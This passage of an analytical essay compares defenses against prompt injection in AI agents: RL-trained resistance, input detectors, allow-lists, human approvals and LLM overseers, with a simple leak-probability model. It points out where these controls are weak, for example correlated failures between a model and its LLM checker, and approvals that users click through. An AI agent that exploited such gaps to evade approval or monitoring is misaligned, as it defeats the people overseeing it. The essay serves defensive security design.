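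The lack of tests matters more for some controls than for others. A database account without permission to delete tables can't delete them, provided the database works, so no experiment is needed to show this. Human approval does need testing, because it depends on what people do when they are busy, and a design document can't establish that. Logging generally helps after a leak. It can't recover the records, but it can show which ones left and help the firm stop a second leak.

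### Whether better models could be enough

Some agent developers put more hope in the model itself. In mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Zenity's Michael Bargury welcomed Meta's hard limits and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said prompt injection could be fixed. OpenAI's public position is more guarded. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's view that such attacks may never be fully solved, but The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes it as optimistic about reducing the risk.

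OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trains with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains an updated version of the agent's model to resist it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, the company also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and the other safeguards around the agent.

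Training can help with decisions for which nobody can write a fixed rule, such as whether a reply to Larkfield should mention another customer's discount. It can also make an agent less likely to accept a false staff count, which a destination check would not catch, and it doesn't interrupt the user. However, the automated attacker may miss attacks that a person would find, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that trained models fail on unfamiliar text.

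Detectors that screen incoming text have a similar weakness. OpenAI says they usually miss fully developed attacks because detecting one is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OWASP gives the firmest advice. Its 2026 edition, as quoted by Invicti, tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Taken literally, the first part would mean abandoning training that seems to have made attacks much harder. Citadelo interprets the advice more moderately, as making prevention a lower priority.

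An OpenAI executive compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, which people learned to live with. Willison replied that ordinary users never really learned to avoid viruses, and that the fight against them has gone better on phones, which tightly restrict what software can do. OpenAI's efforts did little to change his scepticism about browser agents.

The two approaches reduce different terms in the earlier formula for expected leaks. Training lowers p, the chance that planted text succeeds with the model, and output checks lower b, the share of bad outputs that get through. If p is 1% and b is 5%, one hostile text in 2,000 causes a leak, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be independent if the output check is another language model, since text that works on one may work on the other. A fixed list of allowed recipients avoids that problem, but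 if the list is wrong, the model is the only remaining defense.

The case for using both is strong, and few of the documents argue for training alone. The remaining dispute is over whether a good enough model could ever justify removing the restrictions. Meta's "until" leaves that open. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, though it says this won't always be feasible or affordable. Firms already let employees email strangers without a supervisor reading every message, but an attacker can rehearse against a widely sold model thousands of times and then use what works on every firm that has it, which is much harder to do with employees. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks, so there is no agreed way to show that a model is good enough.

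### The cost to usefulness

The practical argument for fewer restrictions is strong. Strict allow-lists already hamper sales and research agents, and OWASP's advice to avoid open-ended tools, such as unrestricted web fetching, would rule out most general research assistants if followed strictly. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting permissions for one task and revoking them immediately afterwards, but points out that much of an agent's value comes from recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

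Approvals restore some of that freedom but take up the user's time. Meta concedes that they work poorly for background processes, because nobody is waiting to answer. The Forum adds that a person can't practically review every output when several agents work in parallel, and that users who click through requests may create only an "illusion of oversight". Strict designs can reduce how many tasks an agent completes, as CaMeL did in the AgentDojo experiments.

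The objection is much weaker for an agent with a narrow job, such as the support agent, which contacts only one outside service. Its permissions can be equally narrow. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not determine what an agent may do, so the firm can let the agent log in to the sales database without letting it edit prices.

For broader agents, the Forum suggests that people might step in only for consequential, sensitive or low-confidence actions, while routine steps run automatically. Meta is researching "oversight agents" that could take over some approvals entirely. That would restore much of the speed lost to human approval, but a model would again be making the decision. An overseer given only the user's request and the proposed call would be harder to mislead than one also given the planted text, but it would have less context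 for judging whether the call made sense.
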